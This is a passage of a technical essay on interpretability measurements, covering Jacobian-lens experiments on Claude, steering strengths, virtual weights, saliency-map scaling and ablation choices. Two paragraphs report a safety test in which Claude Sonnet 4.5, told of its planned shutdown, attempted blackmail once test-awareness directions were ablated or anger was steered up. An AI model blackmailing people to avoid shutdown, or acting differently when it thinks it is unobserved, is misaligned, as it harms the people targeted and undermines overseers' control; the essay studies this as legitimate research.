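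1. For one prompt, compute how a tiny change in the residual stream at some layer and token position would change the last layer's residual stream, both at that position and at every later one. For tiny changes, a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian describes this relationship.
2. Average these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation h by J, then apply the model's own final normalization and its output matrix W, so that lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).
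4. Sort the tokens by score and show the highest.

The averaging matters because the slopes for a single prompt mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses that word's concept in that prompt. The average keeps mostly the general tendency and covers words the model might say later as well as the next word.

In one example, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's component for "spider" with one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

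Each token has a lens vector in each layer, which is the token's row of WJ. A model has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so a sum of enough lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of at most k lens vectors with non-negative strengths, where k is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum, and the remainder is the activation minus that sum.

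In the middle layers, a typical activation contained about 25 lens vectors at strengths above chance. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained.

### Swapping a small part of a concept

In the central experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they removed the component for the item the model had chosen and added an equally large component for another. If the model was about to say "Soccer", they might swap in "Rugby". They used only replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers and counted a swap as successful if the replacement reached the top five.

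To compare the J-space with everything else, they first made a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Share of its length | Successful swaps |
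|---|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | not applicable | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% (median) | about 25% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | about 97% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens components held at their original values | about 93% | about 97% | 0% |

The last row is a control for the possibility that a later layer might recognise the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space, where it could affect the answer. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder's small effect disappeared.

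An overseer who ranked the two parts by variance would have dismissed the one that controls the answer, which is a clear case of false negligibility. But the gap between 59% and 5% needs careful interpretation, because the researchers rescaled every change to the same length. The J-space part is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that a change of a given length has a much larger effect along the J-space part, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

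A second test partly fills this gap. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a concept to them while it read the user's message, and asked what it detected. With each at its best strength, the J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often as the lens vectors alone. The remainder produced few, even at strengths several times larger, so its greater natural length is unlikely to make up for its weaker effect.

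The lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, so it's not surprising that they control which word the model says. A test on two-step questions is harder to explain this way, because the researchers swapped an intermediate concept that the model never says. For each of 90 prompts, they built a probe for the unspoken concept, such as China in a question about the country's capital. The J-space part held 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part gave the new concept's answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the relevant lens components fixed, the 28% fell to 6%.

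### Removing what is there

Ablation tests a component at its natural size, because it removes only what the activation already contains. Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each token and removed the activation's component along each, over a range of layers. They left out vectors for words that the model was already likely to output next, so that the ablation would mainly affect the model's reasoning.

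Removing these components over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But the same ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a passage, and most predictions of ordinary text changed little.

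The remainder also affects what the model does. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An overseer couldn't have learned from a share of variance which tasks depended on which part.

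A small component can have such effects partly because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. A feed-forward block in the middle layers typically gave an output about ten times as large for a lens vector as for a random direction of the same length. Suppose a concept vector of length 1 has a J-space part of length 0.25 and a remainder of length 0.97. If the block multiplies the J-space part by 10 and the remainder by 1, their lengths become 2.5 and 0.97, so the smaller part is now the larger. This is a rough guide, because Gurnee and colleagues measured each direction by itself, and a real block responds to everything in the activation at once.

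Small components can also matter in a safety test. Researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers ablated the lens vectors for about two dozen such words. The share of runs in which it explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%.

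### Longer vectors and crowded lists

At Anthropic's request, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) reviewed the work in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He found the case for a shared store of intermediate concepts convincing, but had doubts about some of the evidence. In the blackmail test, for example, the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing words like "fake". Writing that the scenario was a test might have made the model less likely to attempt blackmail, so the effect could come from losing those words rather than from losing an unspoken awareness.

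Nanda and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. They left out the first four tokens of each because their activations were unusually long, a familiar sign of massive activations. He reports that the core claims replicated, though some of the individual results were weak:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
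| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding concepts across languages, and words behind typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The result for two-step questions leaves open a simpler explanation, that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might be similar enough that swapping one partly swaps the other. Gurnee and colleagues had addressed this in Claude by showing that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to separate the two, and that the failures might come from mistakes in his experiments or a less capable model. The experiments he describes don't include the split into a J-space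 part and a remainder, so the figures of 59% and 5% still come only from Anthropic's own work.

Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives. One possible cause is the length of the tokens' vectors. A token's score before softmax is its vector's length times the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between them, so a long vector can score highly even if it points only roughly in the right direction. Nanda suspects this may rank English words higher in the lists, if their output vectors are longer than those for other languages. He still thinks the overall evidence suggests that Claude represents many concepts in English by default.

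A simple example shows how much vector length could matter. Suppose the scores of irrelevant words are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for short vectors and 1.5 for vectors 1.5 times as long. About 1 in 740 of the short vectors would then score above 3, compared with 1 in 44 of the long ones. Even if only a tenth of all words had long vectors, they would make up about two thirds of the words scoring above 3. An overseer would see a list made up mostly of words with long vectors, although none of the words had anything to do with the activation.

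Dividing each score by the vector's length would remove the advantage of longer vectors, but it would also hide any real tendency they have to affect the output more. Sorting causes another problem, because a ranked list always has a top entry. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gives mostly uninterpretable words, and a display that shows only ranks would present them the same way as informative ones.

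Nanda also warns that errors in the lens matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose a lens vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses. To move the activation by 1 unit along the true direction, a researcher must add 2 units of the lens vector, which also moves it by 1.73 units in directions unrelated to the concept. Adding more of the lens vector increases both the intended and the unrelated movement.

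### How large a steering strength of 0.5 is

Steering displays often give a strength without saying what it is relative to. Unlike these displays, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives each strength as a multiple of the average length of the residual stream vectors at the steered layer. The paper reports steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for emotions such as "blissful" and "hostile".

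To find these directions, the researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted its choices to Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

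Steering the model toward "blissful" at a strength of 0.5 while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering it toward "hostile" lowered the score by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change a 50% chance of choosing the activity to about 77% and 15% respectively. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each emotion's natural activation had predicted the model's preferences.

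A strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation, which is a larger change than it sounds. If the two are perpendicular, the added vector makes up 20% of the new activation's variance, twice the largest share that Gurnee and colleagues found for the whole J-space. In the emotion experiment, the researchers also applied the vector across several layers. Their results show that emotion directions can change the model's preferences, but not that they have effects this large at their natural strengths.

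The average can also mislead. Suppose a text has 99 tokens with activations of length 10 and a first token with a massive activation of length 1,000. The average length is 19.9, so a strength of 0.5 times that average adds a vector about as long as an ordinary token's activation. Leaving the first token out lowers the average to 10, and the same strength then adds a vector half as long.

However, the vectors' large size alone doesn't explain these effects. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same relative strength on models that take both images and text, in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They added emotion vectors while Qwen3-VL processed photographs of faces. The log probability of the matching emotion rose by 4.96 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 140, while competing emotions became less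 likely. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. On another set of photographs, steering changed the predicted emotion in 47% of cases but the predicted gender in only 2%.

Xing and colleagues also removed the directions for all six emotions they studied. This harmed the model's recognition of emotions much more than removing an equal number of random directions did, so the emotion directions affect this recognition at their natural size too.

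Their emotion vectors are another example of a small share with a large effect. One set came from written stories and another from images, and the two vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Each vector therefore accounts for only 2 to 10% of the other's variance (the square of the cosine similarity), yet the two sets steered the models in similar ways. The small part they share might cause the effect, as with the J-space, or the parts that differ might produce the same effect through different mechanisms. An overseer who compared the vectors by cosine similarity alone would probably expect them to behave differently.

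Increasing the strength of steering can also change the kind of effect it has. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a blackmail test on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased the rate of blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The article reports the direction of such effects but not the steering strengths, so a reader can't tell how strongly the researchers had to steer the model to produce them.

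### Large weights with little effect

The same gap between size and effect appears in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices to find the direct connection between every pair of parts, such as an input token and the logit of an output token. They call these connections virtual weights, and the model has about 331 million of them.

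Many virtual weights are by-products of compression. The model has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 coordinates, so the vectors for different tokens overlap. A useful connection between two tokens can therefore create connections between other tokens that are unrelated. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. They used two measures to find such weights.

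Effectiveness estimates how far removing a weight would change the output probabilities, as a KL divergence averaged over a large sample of text:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

The vector a contains the amount the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts, weighted by each token's probability. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, which is correct because the softmax output doesn't change. For a weight w that affects only one token's logit, the formula becomes ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p), where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is that token's probability.

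A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when the researchers remove it. Helpfulness is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse, so a highly effective weight can still be harmful.

A large weight can have almost no effect if the factor p(1 − p), which is also the slope of softmax, is tiny. Suppose one source has a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million, and another has a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20%. If both sources are equally active, w²p(1 − p) is 0.000009 for the larger weight and 0.16 for the smaller, which makes the smaller weight almost 18,000 times as effective.

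The researchers found a real example in how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", it should predict "E", but the largest weight from "IN" to any output token points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the prediction worse. The weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

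Among all the weights from "IN" to output tokens, the median weight was about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the highest. Squaring the weights accounts for only a ninefold difference, so most of this gap comes from how likely each target token is. A bar chart of weights would show an overseer thousands of connections that look similarly important, almost all of which would be too small to see on a chart of effectiveness.

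For this measure, the impression that the smallest values don't matter is mostly correct. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of all virtual weights, the model's loss on new text rose by only about 0.01 nats, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token had an average relative drop of about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats and lowered that probability by about 7%. Removing the same number of weights by size, smallest first, raised the loss far more. A small measured effect was therefore a much better reason to ignore a weight than a small size.

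The remaining 30% still amounted to about 99 million weights, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, but a small fraction of them provided most of the total benefit. The researchers estimated that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, assuming the effects of removing several weights add up.

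Helpful and harmful weights occurred throughout the range of sizes, but some of the largest were important. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and the fragments of code that begin Chinese characters. These weights help the model predict what comes next, and re-sorting the feature's weights by effectiveness barely changed the list.

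In another case, large weights cancelled each other out. A feature that responds to line breaks in computer code had its largest positive weights from token positions, which suggested that it depended on where a token was in the text. But position also affected the feature through attention, and this second contribution fell by almost exactly as much as the direct one rose, so their sum was nearly constant. The feature relied on attention to detect code and on negative weights from other whitespace tokens to avoid responding to them, neither of which would have appeared in a list of its largest positive weights.

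Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output but not whether the change is an improvement. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but lower in the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, sorting by effectiveness moved some irrelevant Arabic tokens down the list but left other harmful connections near the top. Only helpfulness could identify them, and calculating it for every weight required too much compute, even in this tiny model.

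## Saliency maps: what rescaling each picture does to the evidence

Unlike a list of weights sorted by size, a saliency map usually doesn't show how large its values are, because most software, like Matplotlib, sets the colour scale separately for each picture.

### Three ways to score a pixel

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* begins with the gradient map. For each pixel, the software computes the gradient, or slope, of a class's score with respect to that pixel's value. The slope can be zero even when the pixel matters. Suppose the score rises by the same amount as a pixel's value x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 3 the slope is 0, but resetting x to 0 would lower the score by 1.

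Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging slopes along a straight path from a baseline image, often an all-black one, to the actual image:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope for pixel i along the path

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value in the image and bᵢ is its value in the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the pixel scores 3 × ⅓ = 1. The pixels' scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. This property, called completeness, makes the size of the scores meaningful.

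Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. That layer's output is a stack of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class's logit over each grid to get a weight α, then computes

ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as an irrelevant one. The software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the photograph 224 by 224, each score covers 32 by 32 pixels. Smooth interpolation between the scores can give a coloured patch an outline that seems to follow an object. This precision is false because the map contains only 49 values.

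### The same picture from 0.9 and 0.009

Suppose a model produces Integrated Gradients scores for "pneumonia" on two chest X-rays. The scores summed within each of three regions show the same pattern in both X-rays, but are a hundred times smaller in the second.

| Region | First X-ray | Second X-ray | Either one divided by its own maximum | First on a common scale (0–255) | Second on a common scale (0–255) |
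|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 255 | 3 |
| Right lung | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.50 | 128 | 1 |
| Background | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 26 | 0 |

If two saliency maps have the same pattern but the second has much smaller values, software that scales each map by its own maximum produces identical pictures. On a common scale of 256 brightness levels, the second is nearly black.

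The first map's scores add up to 1.44, and the second's add up to 0.0144. If the scores are in logits and the model chooses between two options, the first total would raise a probability of 50% to 81%, while the second would raise it only to 50.4%. A bright left lung in the second picture could therefore mislead a clinician by making weak evidence look strong.

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) computed Integrated Gradients for a network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and then replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The total of the scores fell towards zero because the network no longer favoured the right digit. But the pictures kept their full contrast, because the software had rescaled each one's pixel values to run from 0 to 255.

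### Colour channels and signs

Before scaling, the software has to combine each pixel's scores for red, green and blue into one. Suppose the scores are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Adding them gives 0, which leaves the pixel blank. Adding their absolute values gives 1.0, and taking the largest absolute value gives 0.5. In a gradient map, a sum of 0 means that slightly brightening all three colours by the same amount would not change the output. Changing the pixel's hue still might, but a reader can't tell that from a blank pixel.

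Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray contributes +2 to the score for pneumonia and a clear area contributes −2. An absolute-value map shows two equally bright regions, and an overseer could easily take both as reasons for the diagnosis. But if the contributions add, replacing the clear area with the baseline would raise the score by 2.

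A colour map can make positive scores look negative even when the software has kept their signs. *Visualizing Results*, a page in the manual for the Python attribution library Zennit, shows this with scores from −0.5 to 1. By default, Zennit spreads the scores from minimum to maximum across a scale from blue through white to red. White then falls at the midpoint, 0.25, so a score of +0.1 looks pale blue, as if the pixel counted against the class. The page warns that this makes the scores look predominantly negative. A symmetric option sets the range to −1 to 1, which puts white at zero.

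### Clipping and the long tail

When a few pixels have much higher scores than the rest, like massive activations in a language model, dividing by the maximum also makes most of the other pixels too faint to see. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines a photograph that a network had classified as a fireboat. On a plain linear scale, only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total score. They covered water jets on the left but missed the jets on the right and the boat itself.

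Among the pixels that together held 75% of the total score, the weakest had a score 1/25 of the maximum. Its brightness was about 10 out of 255, too dark to tell from black. Clipping every score above the 99th percentile reduced the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the brightness to about 50, which is visible. However, it also made all the pixels in the top 1% look equally important.

Choosing a clipping threshold involves a trade-off. In the same paper, ophthalmologists who compared maps of retinal images preferred the unclipped version about two to one, mostly because more aggressive clipping also brought out features irrelevant to the diagnosis. But a developer can learn about the model from such features. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the image, which is not a sign of disease. The model may have learned that a particular make of camera was used on more patients with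 certain types of the disease.

Overlaying the map on the photograph involves a similar trade-off, because the colours hide details that a clinician wants to inspect. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest drawing only the outlines of the highest-scoring regions, which leaves the image clear but removes all differences in strength within each outline.

### What current tools do by default

Three current tools make different choices for the programmer:

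| Tool | Colour channels | Sign | Default scale | Common scale for several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Added together | Absolute value | Zero to a clipped maximum, for each image | No option in the standard image function |
| Zennit | Left to the programmer | Kept | Minimum to maximum | The programmer can set both limits |
| Julia-XAI | Added together | Kept | Each image's own values | One setting scales the whole batch together |

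Captum, a widely used library from Meta, clips by share of the total score. By default, it gives full colour to the highest-scoring pixels that together hold 2% of the total. In the fireboat example, this rule would clip at most about 130 pixels, since the top 500 held 7.7%. Clipping a million-pixel image at the 99th percentile would clip about 10,000 pixels. Two developers could both report that they had "clipped the outliers" and produce very different pictures from the same scores.

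Captum also warns that results "may be misleading" if the value it divides by is below 0.00001. The second X-ray's map would normally produce no warning, because its scores are hundreds of times larger than that. When the warning does appear, it is in the programmer's console, not on the picture. The colour bar is off by default, and turning it on doesn't restore the lost information, because it shows the rescaled values from 0 to 1.

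Julia-XAI, a group of packages for the Julia programming language, rescales each heatmap separately by default. According to its manual, this is so that a heatmap doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The manual suggests using a common scale to compare maps that explain the same output on different images.

### Randomizing the model

In the best-known test of saliency maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A map that explains what the model has learned should change when those weights are replaced. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

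Gradient maps and Grad-CAM differed substantially between a trained network and a random one. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture for both. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, a bird was still recognisable in the map, and the absolute scores still had a high rank correlation with the original ones. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. An overseer looking at absolute values could therefore have mistaken a map of a largely random network for an explanation of the trained one.

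Sundararajan and Taly had already raised this objection to an earlier version of the work, along with another about black pixels. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Two unrelated sets of positive scores that are both zero in the same 80% of places have a rank correlation of about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly compared absolute scores only at the other pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Even that correlation had little to do with the network, since multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gave 0.42. They claimed only that this test had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy.

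Adebayo and colleagues responded in the fuller paper by reporting results with and without signs. They acknowledged that rescaling every map to between −1 and 1 hides the total that Integrated Gradients preserves, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the pictures. That is a fair description of the usual display, but the problem with this display is that the software removes the total before anyone sees the picture.

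### Why a random model can still give a similar map

Later work showed that even a sound method can produce a similar map after randomization. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the usual test images contain one centred object. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, so its map can resemble the trained network's. They made images with both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps differed from the random network's.

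Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomizing a model's weights often leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. In ResNet-34, an image classifier whose layers add to a running signal much as a transformer's do, randomizing one late layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, so an accurate saliency map should also stay similar. Large activations in the untouched early layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but the activations in one are ten times as large. When the larger activations raise a neuron's input under random weights, the smaller ones match or exceed that increase at most about 3% of the time.

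A map of random numbers also gets an excellent score on the randomization test, because it changes completely every time someone recomputes it, yet it explains nothing. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the drop in the model's output, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. They conclude that randomization can show whether a map depends on the model's weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

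Binder and colleagues also criticised dividing by the maximum before comparing maps. The maximum depends on a single pixel, so if that pixel's score doubles, every other value in the rescaled map halves. They divided by the root mean square of all the scores instead. They note that scaling for viewing and scaling for numerical comparison have different goals, and that dividing by the maximum suits only viewing.

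### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the randomization test, but they now treat it as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the shortcomings that Binder and colleagues found and uses the test only alongside others. One method in that paper produced almost the same maps after the learned weights in the last three layers were replaced with random ones, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

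There is still no settled way to measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares the absolute values of scores, because a sign may mean different things in the two models, and cautions that similarity can stay deceptively high. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports two kinds of correlation, one higher than the other but both below 0.5.

The clearest example is in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical-image model that produces its own maps. After randomization, the maps' rank correlation with the originals was negative, and the top tenth of image patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are positive and nearly uniform. For example, maps with scores of 10, 11, 9 and 10, 9, 11 have a cosine similarity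 of 0.99, although their rankings are exactly opposite.

### Moving the zero point

Another test changes how the image is encoded without changing the model's behaviour. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a digit classifier whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The adjusted network had the same weights, answers and gradients as the original.

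Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value changed anyway. The score of a black pixel with a gradient of 0.3 went from 0 × 0.3 = 0 to −1 × 0.3 = −0.3, and the score of a white pixel with the same gradient went from 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 to 0 × 0.3 = 0. The maps now highlighted the background and left the digit's strokes blank, although the model had not changed.

The Integrated Gradients map also changed when the baseline was all zeros, since zero now meant white. It stayed the same when the baseline was defined as the darkest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the pattern appeared in the maps for both baselines. In defense of Integrated Gradients, if the developer shifts the baseline image by the same pattern, xᵢ − bᵢ is unchanged and so is the map. The test therefore shows that the scores can't be interpreted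 without knowing the baseline, which a finished picture rarely identifies.

A poor baseline can also hide real evidence. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an X-ray in which black pixels mark a fracture. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero, so the map shows the fracture as unimportant. Changing the colour scale cannot correct this, because the scores themselves are zero.

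Gradient maps passed the shift test, but a related change to the logits can alter them. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a developer can add the same function of the image to every logit without changing any probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that this can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided the problem in the fireboat example by explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit.

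### Removing pixels and retraining

A third kind of test intervenes on the input. If a map is right about which pixels matter, removing the highest-scoring ones should hurt the model most. But a photograph full of blank pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could cause errors. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR, to separate the two causes:

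1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their scores.
2. Remove a fixed percentage of the top pixels from each.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images, repeating the training five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in favour of the map.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports one such test on small photographs, in which accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had been removed. This may not mean the ranking was wrong, because the new network can learn from whatever remains. If an image contains the same clue in two places, removing one copy doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on that copy. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is lost with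 the removed pixels, which may differ from the information the original network used.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in two ways that involved no model. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. By the test's standard, a random rectangle is therefore a far better explanation than random dots.

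Blurring real saliency maps before ranking the pixels lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better result for the maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. It also improved the results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a newer variant designed to reduce such biases. A good result may therefore reflect smooth patches of colour more than an accurate account of the model.

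ROAR also can't detect the error in the two X-ray maps. It uses only the order of the scores within each image, so it removes the same pixels for maps that peak at 0.9 and 0.009 and gives them the same result.

### When "where?" is enough

The best defence of per-image scaling is that it is meant only to show which parts of an image mattered most, not how much they mattered. A clinician who wants to know which part of one X-ray most affected one diagnosis doesn't need a scale shared with other patients' maps, and a shared scale might make the map too dark to read.

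This defence holds when the reader is looking at one image, one class and one model, and knows from another source that the scores are large enough to matter. The software must also preserve the proportions between scores. Dividing by the maximum does this, but min-max rescaling does not. In the earlier example of a glowing corner, min-max rescaling spread scores of 0.0010 to 0.0011 across the whole range of colours, so the picture was misleading even about where the evidence was.

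The defence of per-image scaling fails when an overseer compares maps. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a researcher who compares maps from different stages of a model's training. When each map is scaled separately, an early version of the model that has learned almost nothing can produce a map as vivid as the finished model's.

However, a common scale is not always the right correction. Suppose the two X-ray maps had shown gradients of a probability instead of Integrated Gradients scores. In a model with two options, such a gradient includes the slope of softmax, p(1 − p), which is about a hundred times smaller at a probability of 99.75% than at 50%. Even if every pixel had the same effect on the logits, the second map could be a hundred times fainter only because the model was more confident, and it would look nearly blank on a common scale.

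Integrated Gradients has an advantage here because its attributions add up to the change in the output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each map with the class, the prediction score and the sign of the evidence shown. If the label also gave the baseline and the total, 1.44 for one X-ray and 0.0144 for the other, the software could still scale each image separately for contrast without making the two maps look equally important.

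## When the intervention is the misleading measurement

Ablating an activation, like blanking out pixels in a photograph, can put a model in a state that never occurred in training. The measured effect then includes changes caused by that unusual state. Interventions can therefore make an unused component look important or hide the role of an important one.

### What to put in place of a removed value

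*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can damage a model's output. Deletion is the loss of information the activation carried about the input, and only this loss measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or can contradict the model's other activations.

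Besides zeros and averages, researchers often use the activation's value on a randomly chosen input as the replacement. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two components. A alternates between 9.9 and 10.1 from one input to the next, and B alternates between −1 and 1. The average squared change in the output is then:

| Replacement value | Ablating A | Ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100.01 | 1 |
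| Value from a random input | 0.02 | 2 |
| Average | 0.01 | 1 |

A looks a hundred times as important as B when each is replaced with zero, but only a hundredth as important when each is replaced with its average. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behaved like A, since zeroing them ruined the model and setting them to their averages did no harm.

Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do less, because the damage from random replacements is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Any damage above this minimum is spoofing. They measured the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. For the median component, the minimum was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, 17.7% of the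 damage from random replacement and 33.0% of the damage from averaging, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

The ranking of components also depended on the replacement value. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value from the same sentence with different names, so that it still fitted most of the context. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zeros, about 0.83 for averages and random values, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. The reference is itself an ablation, so the comparison can't prove which ranking is right.

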